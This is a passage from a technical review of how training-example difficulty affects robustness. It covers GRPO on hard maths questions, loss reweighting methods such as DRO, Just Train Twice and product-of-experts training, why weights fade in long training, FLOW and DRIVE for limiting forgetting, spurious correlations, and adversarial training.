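The hardest tenth of GSM8K still includes questions that these models sometimes solve. Training only on questions that a model almost never solves has given much worse results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports GRPO runs on MATH, a harder dataset, with questions grouped by whether the base model solved them in eight attempts and results averaged over five maths tests.

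| Training questions | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.9% | 36.1% |
| All | 37.6% | 46.7% |
| Solved at least once | 38.1% | 47.6% |
| Never solved | 31.9% | 35.5% |

Training only on unsolved questions removed almost all the benefit, and the larger model scored slightly lower than before training. Leaving those questions out of the full dataset made little difference, raising the average by less than 1 point. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has 30 questions, so a single question moves the average by 0.7 points.

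The harm from questions the model almost never solves seems to come from rare correct answers reached by luck or faulty reasoning. If these questions gave no signal, they would only waste computing time. Wang and colleagues calculate that a single correct answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for a correct answer in an evenly split group, so GRPO reinforces the lucky guess almost four times as strongly.

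On some problems, a model that makes many attempts is likely to guess the right answer at least once. Wang and colleagues found that about a quarter of MATH's answers are whole numbers from −10 to 10. On those problems, a model that picked one of these 21 numbers at random each time would get at least one of 16 attempts right 54% of the time. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing would get four of 16 attempts right on average.

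Training on a single hard question can raise or lower accuracy. In the same study of MATH, researchers trained a separate model on each of ten questions that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Three of the questions never produced a reward, and those models stayed within about 1 point of the base model's 64% accuracy on MATH-500. The models trained on the other seven scored from 48% to 71%. In one run that lowered accuracy, the model learned to output the answer to a geometry problem without any reasoning.

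Small models may do better when trained without hard questions. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, trained models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on MATH, with and without the two hardest of its five difficulty levels. Leaving those levels out raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 36.6% to 38.4% overall, and from 12.5% to 14.9% on the hardest test questions. A random subset of the same size did worse than the full dataset, so the gain did not come from using less data. For the largest model, leaving out the hard levels made almost no difference overall.

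For GRPO, it is sensible to start with questions the model solves occasionally rather than those it has never solved. A question with no correct answers in eight attempts may still be useful, so it is worth sampling more answers before discarding it. The right range of difficulty also changes as the model improves. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) found that moving on to moderately harder questions helped but that going further hurt.

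### Harder questions as a test of robustness

In the GSM8K study, the researchers also claim that training on hard examples improves OOD generalisation. They tested the Qwen3-4B models on 15 problems from AIME 2025, a maths competition with much harder problems, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts was correct. The model trained on the hardest questions solved six problems (40.0%) and the base model solved five (33.3%). Another set of samples could easily reverse this difference, so the result provides almost no evidence about robustness.

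A larger test would still measure only one kind of shift. A model that does better on harder maths problems may be no better at reworded questions, another language or documents from a different source. Training on a mixture of difficulties may be safer when the shift is unknown. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tested this with on-policy distillation, in which a model generates answers and learns from a stronger model's feedback on them. Models trained on only very easy or only very hard maths problems generally did worse than those trained on a varied mixture.

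Studies of difficulty in language models rarely calculate ER, so they often leave open whether a higher OOD score exceeds what higher ID accuracy would usually produce. Comparison with an ordinary run at equal ID accuracy would help here too, on several shifted tests with at least a few hundred questions each.

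## Giving hard examples more weight in the loss

Weighting keeps all the examples, unlike subset selection, and multiplies each one's loss by its own factor, so hard examples can count for more while easy ones still contribute. Upweighting hard examples has raised accuracy on rare groups and on some shifted test sets, but it has usually lowered in-distribution (ID) accuracy by a few points. The weights can lose their effect if training continues until the model fits every example.

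### Ways to set the weights

Weighted training minimises

weighted loss = Σ qᵢ × ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and qᵢ is its share of the total weight, so the shares add up to 1. Ordinary training gives each of the n examples a share of 1/n. *Data Optimization for LLMs* notes that subset selection is an extreme case in which some shares are zero. Drawing examples with probability qᵢ has the same effect on average as weighting their losses by qᵢ.

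Importance weights suit a shift that the developer can describe in advance. If one kind of example will be three times as common in use as in the training data, it gets a weight of 3. To treat K groups equally, each example in a group of size nₖ gets 1/(K × nₖ) of the total weight. Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the background usually matches the bird. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. With its four groups weighted equally, each of these images counts about 21 times as much as it would in unweighted training.

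Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) leaves the shares open and minimises the loss under the worst ones in an allowed set:

minimise over the model: the largest value of Σ qᵢ × ℓᵢ over all allowed q

Different limits on the shares give different methods:

- Group DRO lets only the total weight of each group vary, so it minimises the loss of the worst group. In the algorithm by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, a group's weight grows gradually while its loss is high.
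- CVaR DRO (CVaR stands for "conditional value at risk") allows no share above 1/(αn). This amounts to training on whichever fraction α of the examples currently has the highest loss.
- Entropy-regularised DRO allows any shares but subtracts a penalty for moving away from equal ones.

Two-stage methods train one model and use its mistakes to decide what a second model should concentrate on.

### The exponential weight

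Entropy-regularised DRO has a simple formula for the weights. For a fixed model, it chooses the shares that maximise

Σ qᵢ × ℓᵢ − τ × Σ qᵢ × ln(n × qᵢ)

The second sum is the KL divergence from equal shares. It is zero when all the shares are 1/n and grows as the weight concentrates on fewer examples. The temperature τ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, with a multiplier μ that keeps the sum of the shares at 1, the derivative for each share is zero:

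ℓᵢ − τ × (ln(n × qᵢ) + 1) − μ = 0

Solving for the share gives

qᵢ = (1/n) × exp(ℓᵢ/τ) × exp(−μ/τ − 1)

Only the middle factor differs between examples, so dividing by the total leaves

qᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/τ)

The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (2020) derives the same formula and uses it as the probability of drawing each example.

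For three examples with losses of 0.1, 0.7 and 2.3, the exponentials at temperature τ = 0.7 are 1.15, 2.72 and 26.73, which add up to 30.60. So the examples get about 4%, 9% and 87% of the weight. The table compares these weights with those at a higher and a lower temperature.

| Loss | Probability of the correct label | Share at τ = 7 | Share at τ = 0.7 | Share at τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
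| 0.1 | 90% | 29% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 31% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| 2.3 | 10% | 40% | 87% | over 99.9% |

Training at a high temperature is close to ordinary training, while training at a low one is close to using only the hardest example. The effective number of examples, 1 / Σ qᵢ², is a quick check on how concentrated the weights are. At τ = 0.7, it is 1.3 out of 3.

The formula is very sensitive to label errors. With cross-entropy loss, exp(ℓ/τ) equals p^(−1/τ), where p is the probability the model gives the label. At τ = 0.7, an example with p = 0.001 has about 720 times the weight of one with p = 0.1. A few mislabelled examples could easily dominate a batch, so it makes sense to check the labels first or cap the weights.

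Choosing τ directly is awkward because the right value depends on the scale of the losses. *RAD-TFM* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, instead fixes the allowed KL divergence and solves for the temperature. In the example above, an allowed divergence of 0.64 gives τ = 0.7. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019) updates the temperature by a rule during training.

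### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a two-stage method (JTT) that needs no group labels in the training set:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model on all the data, with each of those examples repeated a fixed number of times.

Training of the first model has to stop before the model memorises the examples it gets wrong. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 epochs worked well, and shorter and longer runs did worse.

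Their other image dataset was CelebA, where the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair. Fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the subgroup of test examples where the model does worst.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
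| Ordinary training | 97.3 | 72.6 | 95.6 | 47.2 |
| CVaR DRO | 96.0 | 75.9 | 82.5 | 64.4 |
| JTT | 93.3 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points on Waterbirds and 34 on CelebA, but lowered average accuracy by 4 points on Waterbirds and almost 8 on CelebA. Across these and two text datasets, worst-group accuracy rose by a mean of 16.2 points and average accuracy fell by a mean of 4.2. On Waterbirds, JTT is a better choice than ordinary training if at least about 22% of the images the model will be used on come from the group where ordinary training does worst, and the rest have the usual mix.

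Worst-group accuracy is not the same as effective robustness (ER). The worst group appears in the training data, though rarely, and Liu and colleagues did not fit a testbed line. The result is good evidence that upweighting helps when the proportions of known groups change, but much weaker evidence that it helps with data from new cameras or a new hospital.

The method seems to work because the first model's mistakes are a good guide to group membership. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the examples that the first model got wrong. When Liu and colleagues replaced each misclassified example with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. The result depended on which groups got more weight and hardly at all on the difficulty of the individual images. If a developer already has group labels, weighting by difficulty is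 probably a poor substitute for using them.

JTT also did much better than CVaR DRO, although both upweight examples with high losses. The main difference is that JTT chooses the examples once, while CVaR DRO chooses them again at every step. When Liu and colleagues updated JTT's list every 10 epochs, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50. Under CVaR DRO, the share of waterbirds on land among the selected examples fluctuated between 1% and 10%. The exponential weight might have the same problem if it is based on the current loss, so fixed weights from an earlier run are a sensible alternative.

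The gains depend heavily on tuning. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below the figures for ordinary training in the table. JTT therefore needs a validation set with group labels. On Waterbirds, just 119 labelled images worked as well as the full set, but half as many gave a worst-group accuracy of only 76.0%.

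### Discounting what a weak model gets right

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, used a weak model more gradually. They first fine-tuned TinyBERT, a language model with 4 million parameters that tends to learn shortcuts. They then froze it and fine-tuned BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, on the same data, calculating the loss on the sum of the two models' logits (the raw scores for each class). This combination is called a product of experts. After training, they used BERT-base alone.

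With two classes, the gradient on the main model's logit has size 1 − σ(m + w), where σ is the logistic function and m and w are the main and weak models' logits for the correct class. Suppose the main model is undecided, so m = 0:

- If the weak model is confident and right (w = 3), the gradient is 0.05.
- If the weak model is also undecided (w = 0), the gradient is 0.50, the same as in ordinary training.
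- If the weak model is confident and wrong (w = −3), the gradient is 0.95.

Examples that are easy for the weak model therefore have about a tenth of their usual influence, and those it gets badly wrong have almost twice their usual influence. Sanh and colleagues found that most of the examples it gets badly wrong fall in the hard-to-learn region of dataset cartography.

They trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS, which targets the shortcut of relying on shared words. The shortcut gives the right answer in half of HANS and the wrong one in the other half. The combined loss adds ordinary cross-entropy, multiplied by a coefficient α:

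loss = product-of-experts loss + α × ordinary loss

| Training | MultiNLI (ID) | HANS, shortcut right | HANS, shortcut wrong | HANS, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 62.4% |
| Product of experts, α = 0 | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 68.8% |
| Combined, α = 0.3 | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 67.9% |

Adding some ordinary loss recovered almost two thirds of the lost in-distribution (ID) accuracy and kept most of the overall gain on HANS. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rose while ID accuracy fell, so effective robustness (ER) would be higher with any upward-sloping testbed line.

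The same coefficient controls the trade-off in question answering. The scores below are F1, which measures the overlap between predicted and correct answers. The OOD test is a version of Adversarial SQuAD.

| α | SQuAD (ID) | Adversarial SQuAD (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1 | 54.9 |
| 0.1 | 85.4 | 56.7 |
| 0.3 | 86.5 | 56.8 |
| 1.9 | 88.1 | 55.1 |
| Ordinary training | 88.7 | 54.0 |

Raising α from 0 to 0.3 improves both ID and OOD performance. Between 0.3 and 1.9, a higher α improves ID performance but lowers OOD performance. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the weak model also learns useful things here, and that removing all of them is excessive.

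The choice of weak model matters a great deal. With a weak model of 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the half of HANS where the shortcut is wrong, but only 3% on the other half and 28% on MultiNLI. It had apparently learned to do the opposite of the shortcut. Testing it only on the difficult half would have hidden this failure.

The gains also do not carry over to every shift. Sanh and colleagues also trained on SNLI and tested on seven other datasets. Product-of-experts training on its own did better than ordinary training on four of them and worse on three. The largest gain was 4.6 points, on SPR, and the largest drop was 6.1 points, on the GLUE diagnostic set.

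### Why weights can stop mattering

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights have a clear effect early in training, but that the effect then fades. After enough epochs, networks trained with most weight ratios between 1:256 and 256:1 were indistinguishable from networks trained without weights.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain this for a broad class of methods that includes importance weights and most forms of DRO. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training.) The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model, which predicts θ · x for an input x. With the squared loss, each step of gradient descent is

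θ ← θ − η × Σ qᵢ × (θ · xᵢ − yᵢ) × xᵢ

where η is the learning rate and yᵢ is the target. Every step adds some multiple of each training input. The weights change the multiples, but the total change in θ always stays in the span of the training inputs, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that span fits every target. Any run that drives the training loss to zero has to end there, whatever its weights were.

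For example, take the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with targets 1 and −1, and start from θ = 0. Gradient descent can only reach points of the form a × (1, 0, 1) + b × (0, 1, 1). Fitting both targets requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = −1, so a = 1, b = −1 and θ = (1, −1, 0). If the second example gets 100 times as much weight, the model fits it sooner, but the final θ is the same. Other values, such as (2, 0, −1), also fit both examples, but gradient descent cannot reach them from this starting point.

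A very wide network behaves almost like a linear model during training, because each parameter barely changes. Zhai and colleagues use this to extend the result to fully connected networks. Their bound on the difference between the weighted and unweighted networks' predictions is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the width, so halving the bound requires a network 16 times as wide.

The result for squared loss requires that:

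- The training inputs are linearly independent. For a wide network, this applies to the gradients of its output at the start of training.
- Each example's weight settles at a constant above zero.
- Both runs start from the same parameters and use a small enough learning rate.
- Training continues until the loss on every example approaches zero.

Classification needs a different argument because the logistic loss never quite reaches zero. The parameters keep growing, but their direction settles on the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the closest training examples as far from the boundary as possible. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain that a weight of 3 is the same as including an example three times, and copies of an example do not move the maximum-margin boundary, so the weights make no difference.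 Zhai and colleagues proved the classification case for linear models, but their result for wide networks requires a small amount of regularisation and covers only test points far enough from the boundary.

The theory describes the end of a very long training run. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) derived a bound on the distance from the maximum-margin direction that shrinks with the logarithm of the number of steps. Halving the bound reached after 1,000 steps would take a million steps, so weights can still matter in a typical fine-tuning run. Xu and colleagues also showed that, for linear models, weights have a lasting effect on the part of the data that the model cannot separate.

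The linear result allows any starting point, so it applies to last-layer fine-tuning with squared loss as long as the inputs are linearly independent. The last layer of a ResNet-50 receives only 2,048 features, so this condition fails when there are more than 2,048 training images. End-to-end fine-tuning can usually fit every example, but pre-trained networks do not start from the random parameters that the wide-network proof assumes. In that case, the theory gives a reason to check whether the effect of the weights fades, but does not guarantee that it will.

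### Keeping the effect of the weights

Early stopping and strong regularisation both prevent the model from fitting every example. Sagawa and colleagues tested them by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on the two image datasets and BERT on MultiNLI. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset | Setting | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 |
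| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 95.7 / 21.3 | 96.6 / 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 / 6.7 | 93.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 95.8 / 37.8 | 93.5 / 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 / 25.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 / 65.7 | 82.0 / 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 / 66.0 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

In the standard setting, the models fitted almost all of the training data, and group DRO made little difference on CelebA and MultiNLI, but it still led ordinary training by 17 points on Waterbirds. Early stopping or a strong L2 penalty (a penalty on large parameters) greatly improved group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the image datasets. With ordinary training, the same measures lowered worst-group accuracy, because a model that cannot fit every example fails on the rare ones first.

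The L2 penalty had to be 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual value for a ResNet-50, and a stronger penalty did not help BERT. This fits another result by Zhai and colleagues, who proved that regularisation too weak to raise the training loss noticeably leaves a wide network close to one trained on the unweighted loss. The 2018 study of importance weighting found that an L2 penalty restored some of the weighting's effect but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that dropout did not help, but found that the L2 penalty helped only when the training data were balanced.

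Fixed weights can fail even with good tuning. Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalties and stopping times, and found that weighting each group by its inverse frequency gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8% on MultiNLI, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. Zhai and colleagues also cite benchmark studies in which reweighting did not significantly beat ordinary training on realistic shifts, even with early stopping.

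Changing the loss function lets example weights matter even when the model fits all the training data. An example's margin z is how far the model's score is on the correct side. Cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as z grows, so an example with weight 100 and margin z + 4.6 has about the same loss as one with weight 1 and margin z, since ln(100) ≈ 4.6. Once margins are in the hundreds, this difference is negligible. Wang and colleagues replaced the exponential tail with a polynomial one, such as 1/z. With 1/z, the upweighted example needs a margin 100 times as large to reach the same loss, and this ratio stays the same however long training lasts.

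They tested the new loss on two image tasks, classifying cats and dogs with ten times as many cats in training, and classifying a small sample of CelebA. They trained without regularisation until the networks fitted all the data. Weighted polynomial losses beat weighted cross-entropy on both tasks, by up to 9%. They worked best with weights more extreme than standard importance weights, such as the squares of those weights on CelebA. With early stopping, the advantage remained on cats and dogs, but the two losses performed similarly on CelebA. A developer who can stop early may therefore gain little from changing the loss. These tests weighted classes and groups, so whether the polynomial loss also helps when examples are weighted by difficulty remains open.

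### Weighting compared with selection

A dropped example has a weight of zero, which breaks the condition that every weight stays positive. In the worked example above, training on the first input alone gives θ = (0.5, 0, 0.5). This predicts 0.5 for the second input, whose target is −1, and further training on the first input will not correct it. Even a tiny positive weight on the second input would eventually bring θ back to (1, −1, 0).

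Selection therefore has a lasting effect, but the model never learns from the dropped examples. This fits the CIFAR-10 experiment, where the network trained only on hard images ended with the lowest ID accuracy. Training on the full dataset with more weight on hard images should reduce accuracy less, but any extra ER might fade as the network fits the easy images too.

A direct test would be to fine-tune on all of CIFAR-10 with exponential weights at several temperatures, and once without weights. If the weighted runs have higher OOD accuracy than the unweighted run at equal ID accuracy, but only in the early epochs, the weights are speeding up the learning of hard images without changing the final model.

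Some evidence from balancing groups and classes favours dropping data. Wang and colleagues found that discarding examples from the larger groups was a strong baseline with ordinary cross-entropy. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, 2024) found that when fine-tuning vision and language models, upweighting the rarer classes could make worst-group accuracy fall during training until it was no better than without weights. Removing data to balance the classes sometimes worked better, depending on how the groups were distributed, and combining the two methods could beat either one alone.

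### Recent tests on fine-tuned models

In *SALMAN*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave more weight to "fragile" examples when fine-tuning language models. An example is fragile if its distances to similar examples change a lot between the model's first and last layers. Fragility differs from difficulty, since a model can classify a fragile example correctly. They added the weights to ROSE, an existing robust fine-tuning method, and tested RoBERTa-base on the usual test data and on AdvGLUE, which contains text altered to mislead models.

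| Task | Usual test, ROSE | Usual test, ROSE with weights | AdvGLUE, ROSE | AdvGLUE, ROSE with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 37.7% | 41.2% |
| RTE | 78.3% | 78.3% | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| QNLI | 92.2% | 92.8% | 44.2% | 48.0% |

Accuracy on the altered text rose by 3.6 to 5.3 points with no loss on the usual tests, whereas training on hard images failed to achieve both. However, all three tasks have two classes, so random guessing would score about 50%, and even the weighted models scored below that on AdvGLUE. The altered text is also a synthetic shift, so the gain may not carry over to natural shifts.

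*DataFlex* (2026) cites two studies on language models more generally. In one, emphasising hard examples improved generalisation in continual training. In the other, giving more weight to higher-loss examples improved convergence and overall performance. Neither finding establishes a gain in OOD accuracy at equal ID accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues instead give more weight to easy examples, to reduce forgetting.

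*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies DRO to GRPO. It sorts questions into difficulty bins that change during training and gives more weight to bins with a high average loss. Using the average stops a bin from gaining weight just because it contains many questions. The weights multiply each answer's advantage, which is always zero on questions the model never answers correctly, so they cannot help with those questions.

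## Giving hard examples less weight or softer labels

Some fine-tuning methods favour easy examples over hard ones. This keeps the model closer to its pre-trained state, so it forgets less, but it usually lowers accuracy on the new task. Softer labels for hard examples help networks resist deliberately altered images. Neither forgetting less nor resisting altered images is the same as effective robustness (ER).

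### Weights that favour easy examples

Sanyal and colleagues call their method FLOW, for "Fine-tuning with Pre-trained Loss-Oriented Weighting". It needs no pre-training data. Before fine-tuning starts, it calculates the pre-trained model's loss ℓᵢ on each example and sets

weight = exp(−ℓᵢ/τ)

where τ is the median of these losses. The weights then stay fixed. This is the exponential weight from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) with the sign reversed. The table compares the two for losses of 0.1, 0.7 and 2.3, whose median is 0.7.

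| Loss | FLOW weight | FLOW share | DRO share at τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 68% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 29% | 9% |
| 2.3 | 0.04 | 3% | 87% |

Mislabelled examples tend to have very high losses, so FLOW gives them almost no weight, which is an advantage on noisy data. *Data Pruning* (2026) found that with strong label noise, performance collapsed when the training set was cut to the examples with the highest EL2N or forgetting scores. However, FLOW also gives very little weight to hard examples with correct labels, because it cannot distinguish them from mislabelled ones.

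The median is a convenient default, but it can fail when the pre-trained model already does well on most of the data. If the median loss is 0.05, an example with a loss of 0.7 gets a weight below one in a million, which effectively drops it. The spread of the weights is therefore worth checking before training.

An image classifier with new classes needs a few extra steps:

1. Train a new final layer on the frozen network, with equal weights.
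2. Calculate the losses and the FLOW weights.
3. Fine-tune the whole network with those weights.
4. Retrain the final layer with equal weights.

### Why the weights limit drift

Sanyal and colleagues analyse a linear model with squared loss and no noise. Let e be the difference between the pre-trained parameters and the best parameters for the new task, so the pre-trained model's error on an input x is e · x. An example is easy if its input has a small component along e, so easy examples contain little information about the change the model needs to make. Giving them more weight slows learning along e.

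If the input features are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, learning along e is slower than in other directions by a factor of

τ / (τ + 2‖e‖²)

With τ set to the median loss, here 0.455‖e‖², the factor is about 0.19. At the analysis's learning rate, 54% of the distance remains after three steps and 2% after 20. Ordinary fine-tuning at a comparable rate covers the whole distance in one step.

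FLOW therefore delays the drift but does not prevent it, much as the effect of other weights fades in long training runs. In this simple case, the model moves in a straight line from the old parameters to the new ones, so stopping partway gives the same result as averaging the two sets of parameters. If both tasks' inputs have the same distribution, the total error across the two tasks is half as large at the halfway point as at either end. When the inputs are correlated, the path curves.

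### What FLOW preserves and what it costs

Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned networks pre-trained on ImageNet on six image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and sets of flowers, cars and dogs. The table gives average accuracy on the new tasks and accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning.

| Method | ResNet-18, new tasks | ResNet-18, ImageNet | ResNet-50, new tasks | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
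| Before fine-tuning | – | 69.8% | – | 79.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.1% | 19.6% | 91.8% | 36.9% |
| Final layer and batch-norm only | 73.6% | 69.8% | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| Penalty on distance from the start | 88.1% | 34.8% | 91.6% | 44.8% |
| Averaging old and new weights | 80.2% | 54.2% | 81.4% | 61.7% |
| FLOW | 83.9% | 65.2% | 86.3% | 76.1% |

With ResNet-18, FLOW preserved almost 46 more points of ImageNet accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning but lost about 5 points on the new tasks. It also beat weight averaging on both measures.

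The ImageNet scores probably overstate how much ordinary fine-tuning destroys. Sanyal and colleagues measured them by putting the original final layer and batch-norm layers (which rescale activations inside the network) back into the fine-tuned network. Part of the lost accuracy may come from a mismatch between these layers and the fine-tuned ones, which retraining the final layer could repair. It would also be fairer to compare against an ordinary run stopped at 84% on the new tasks, since that run would have drifted less too.

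The trade-off looked better for language models. After fine-tuning on 395,000 maths examples, Gemma 2 2B scored 62.6% on GSM8K with FLOW and 63.4% without it. On MBPP, a programming test, its score fell from 28.4% before fine-tuning to 26.8% with FLOW and 16.8% without it. But a penalty on distance from the starting weights did almost as well, with 62.9% on GSM8K and 24.8% on MBPP.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DRIVE*, later repeated the Gemma experiment and found that FLOW lowered GSM8K accuracy by 3.6 points instead of 0.8, from 63.8% with ordinary fine-tuning to 60.2%. The losses for two Llama models were 4.6 and 3.0 points. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, FLOW reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 88.4%. *DRIVE* promotes a competing method, but these differences are much larger than the variation between its runs. FLOW also did poorly on the tenth of examples with the highest pre-trained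 loss, as would be expected, since it gives those examples the least weight.

Their own method, DRIVE, can favour easy or hard examples. It scores each example as

λ × (−pre-trained loss) + (1 − λ) × current loss

and gives higher scores more weight, with an extra term that rewards diversity. At λ = 1 it favours examples that were easy for the pre-trained model, and at λ = 0 it favours those that are hard for the current one. With a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the results were:

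| λ | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1% | 61.8% |
| 0.4 | 95.2% | 67.3% |
| 0.8 | 94.2% | 73.0% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 76.1% |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.8 recovered more than half of the lost CIFAR-10 accuracy but reduced ImageNet accuracy by 3 points. A developer who wants to limit forgetting should probably avoid λ = 1.

### Less forgetting is not effective robustness

None of these experiments used a shifted version of the new task, so they didn't measure ER. Accuracy on the pre-training task is a poor substitute, since Andreassen and colleagues found that a replay buffer preserved much of a network's ImageNet accuracy but no extra ER.

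FLOW could even reduce ER on CIFAR-10.1. In the 2021 experiment, training on the easiest images gave the lowest ER, and a model that had learned mostly from easy images would do worse on a test set with more hard ones. That result may not carry over to FLOW, because the experiment measured easiness by C-score, while FLOW uses the pre-trained model's own loss and keeps the network closer to its starting point. The case for FLOW is stronger when the starting model is itself robust, as zero-shot CLIP is, because fine-tuning can erode that robustness along with the model's other abilities.

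Comparing FLOW with ordinary fine-tuning on the shifted test set, at equal in-distribution accuracy, would settle the question.

### When easy examples contain a shortcut

An example may be easy only because a misleading feature, such as a water background behind a waterbird, predicts its label. Giving easy examples more weight then makes the model rely more on that feature. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, deliberately train a model this way, using the FLOW formula to weight examples and updating the weights with the current loss after every epoch. They then train a second model to learn what the first one misses.

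They also used EL2N scores to choose a tenth of each of four image datasets, then trained networks on those subsets. In cMNIST, a set of coloured digits, the misleading feature matches the label in 99.5% of the training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Waterbirds | cMNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest tenth | 39.9% | 0.0% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
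| Random tenth | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Hardest tenth | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |

Training on the easiest images gave worse results than training on random ones on every dataset. Training on the hardest images gave far better results than random ones on Waterbirds and cMNIST, where the hardest images are mostly those without the shortcut, and far worse results on the other two datasets. FLOW is less drastic than training on the easiest tenth, but these results are a good reason to check worst-group accuracy before using FLOW on data with a suspected shortcut.

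### Removing hard examples with a misleading feature

A network can learn a shortcut from the hard examples. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, ranked clean CIFAR-10 images by difficulty, drew a line through 100 images of one class (0.2% of the training set), and trained a ResNet-20 on the full dataset. They then tested it on images of another class with the same line. The line caused the network to mislabel almost all of these test images when the 100 training images were the hardest in their class, but almost none when they were the easiest.

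The network learns the line from easy images at first, but stops using it later in training because the object itself is enough to identify the class. In a hard image, the line remains the simplest way to reduce the loss.

Removing a few hard examples may keep a classifier from relying on a spurious correlation. Mulchandani and Kim trained a classifier to tell men from women in CelebA, with glasses on 10% of the men and none of the women. It often misclassified women with glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the images of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on these women with little loss of overall accuracy, while removing up to 97% of the easiest ones did not help. Removing the hardest images from each class, without checking for glasses, also worked.

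Removing hard examples without using group labels fails when the data contain a strong shortcut. A water background makes even an obscure waterbird easy to classify, so the hardest images are mostly those without the shortcut, which the model needs most. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels on Waterbirds and MultiNLI to remove hard examples only from the groups with the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI, while average accuracy fell by 5.6 and 1.7 points, respectively. On Waterbirds they also equalised the class sizes, so not all of that gain comes from removing hard images.

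These results are compatible with the success of Just Train Twice, which depends on most misclassified examples lacking the shortcut. A developer who suspects that a particular feature is a shortcut can compare about 100 of the hardest examples in the affected class with about 100 of the easiest. If the feature is much rarer among the hard examples, they are worth keeping and perhaps upweighting. If it is about equally common in both groups, removing a small share of the hardest examples is worth testing.

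### Memorisation in adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a network for inputs that an attacker has changed to cause errors. At each step, an algorithm searches for a small change to each image that increases the loss as much as possible, and the network trains on the changed images. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test images altered by such an attack.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that networks learn hard examples in this setting only by memorising them. They scored difficulty by how often a network misclassified each image during training. Robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images reached 100% when those images were in the training set, but was 0% when they were left out. Accuracy on easy images was still substantial when they were left out. Some of this contrast comes from how the images were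 selected, because the hard ones were chosen for being misclassified.

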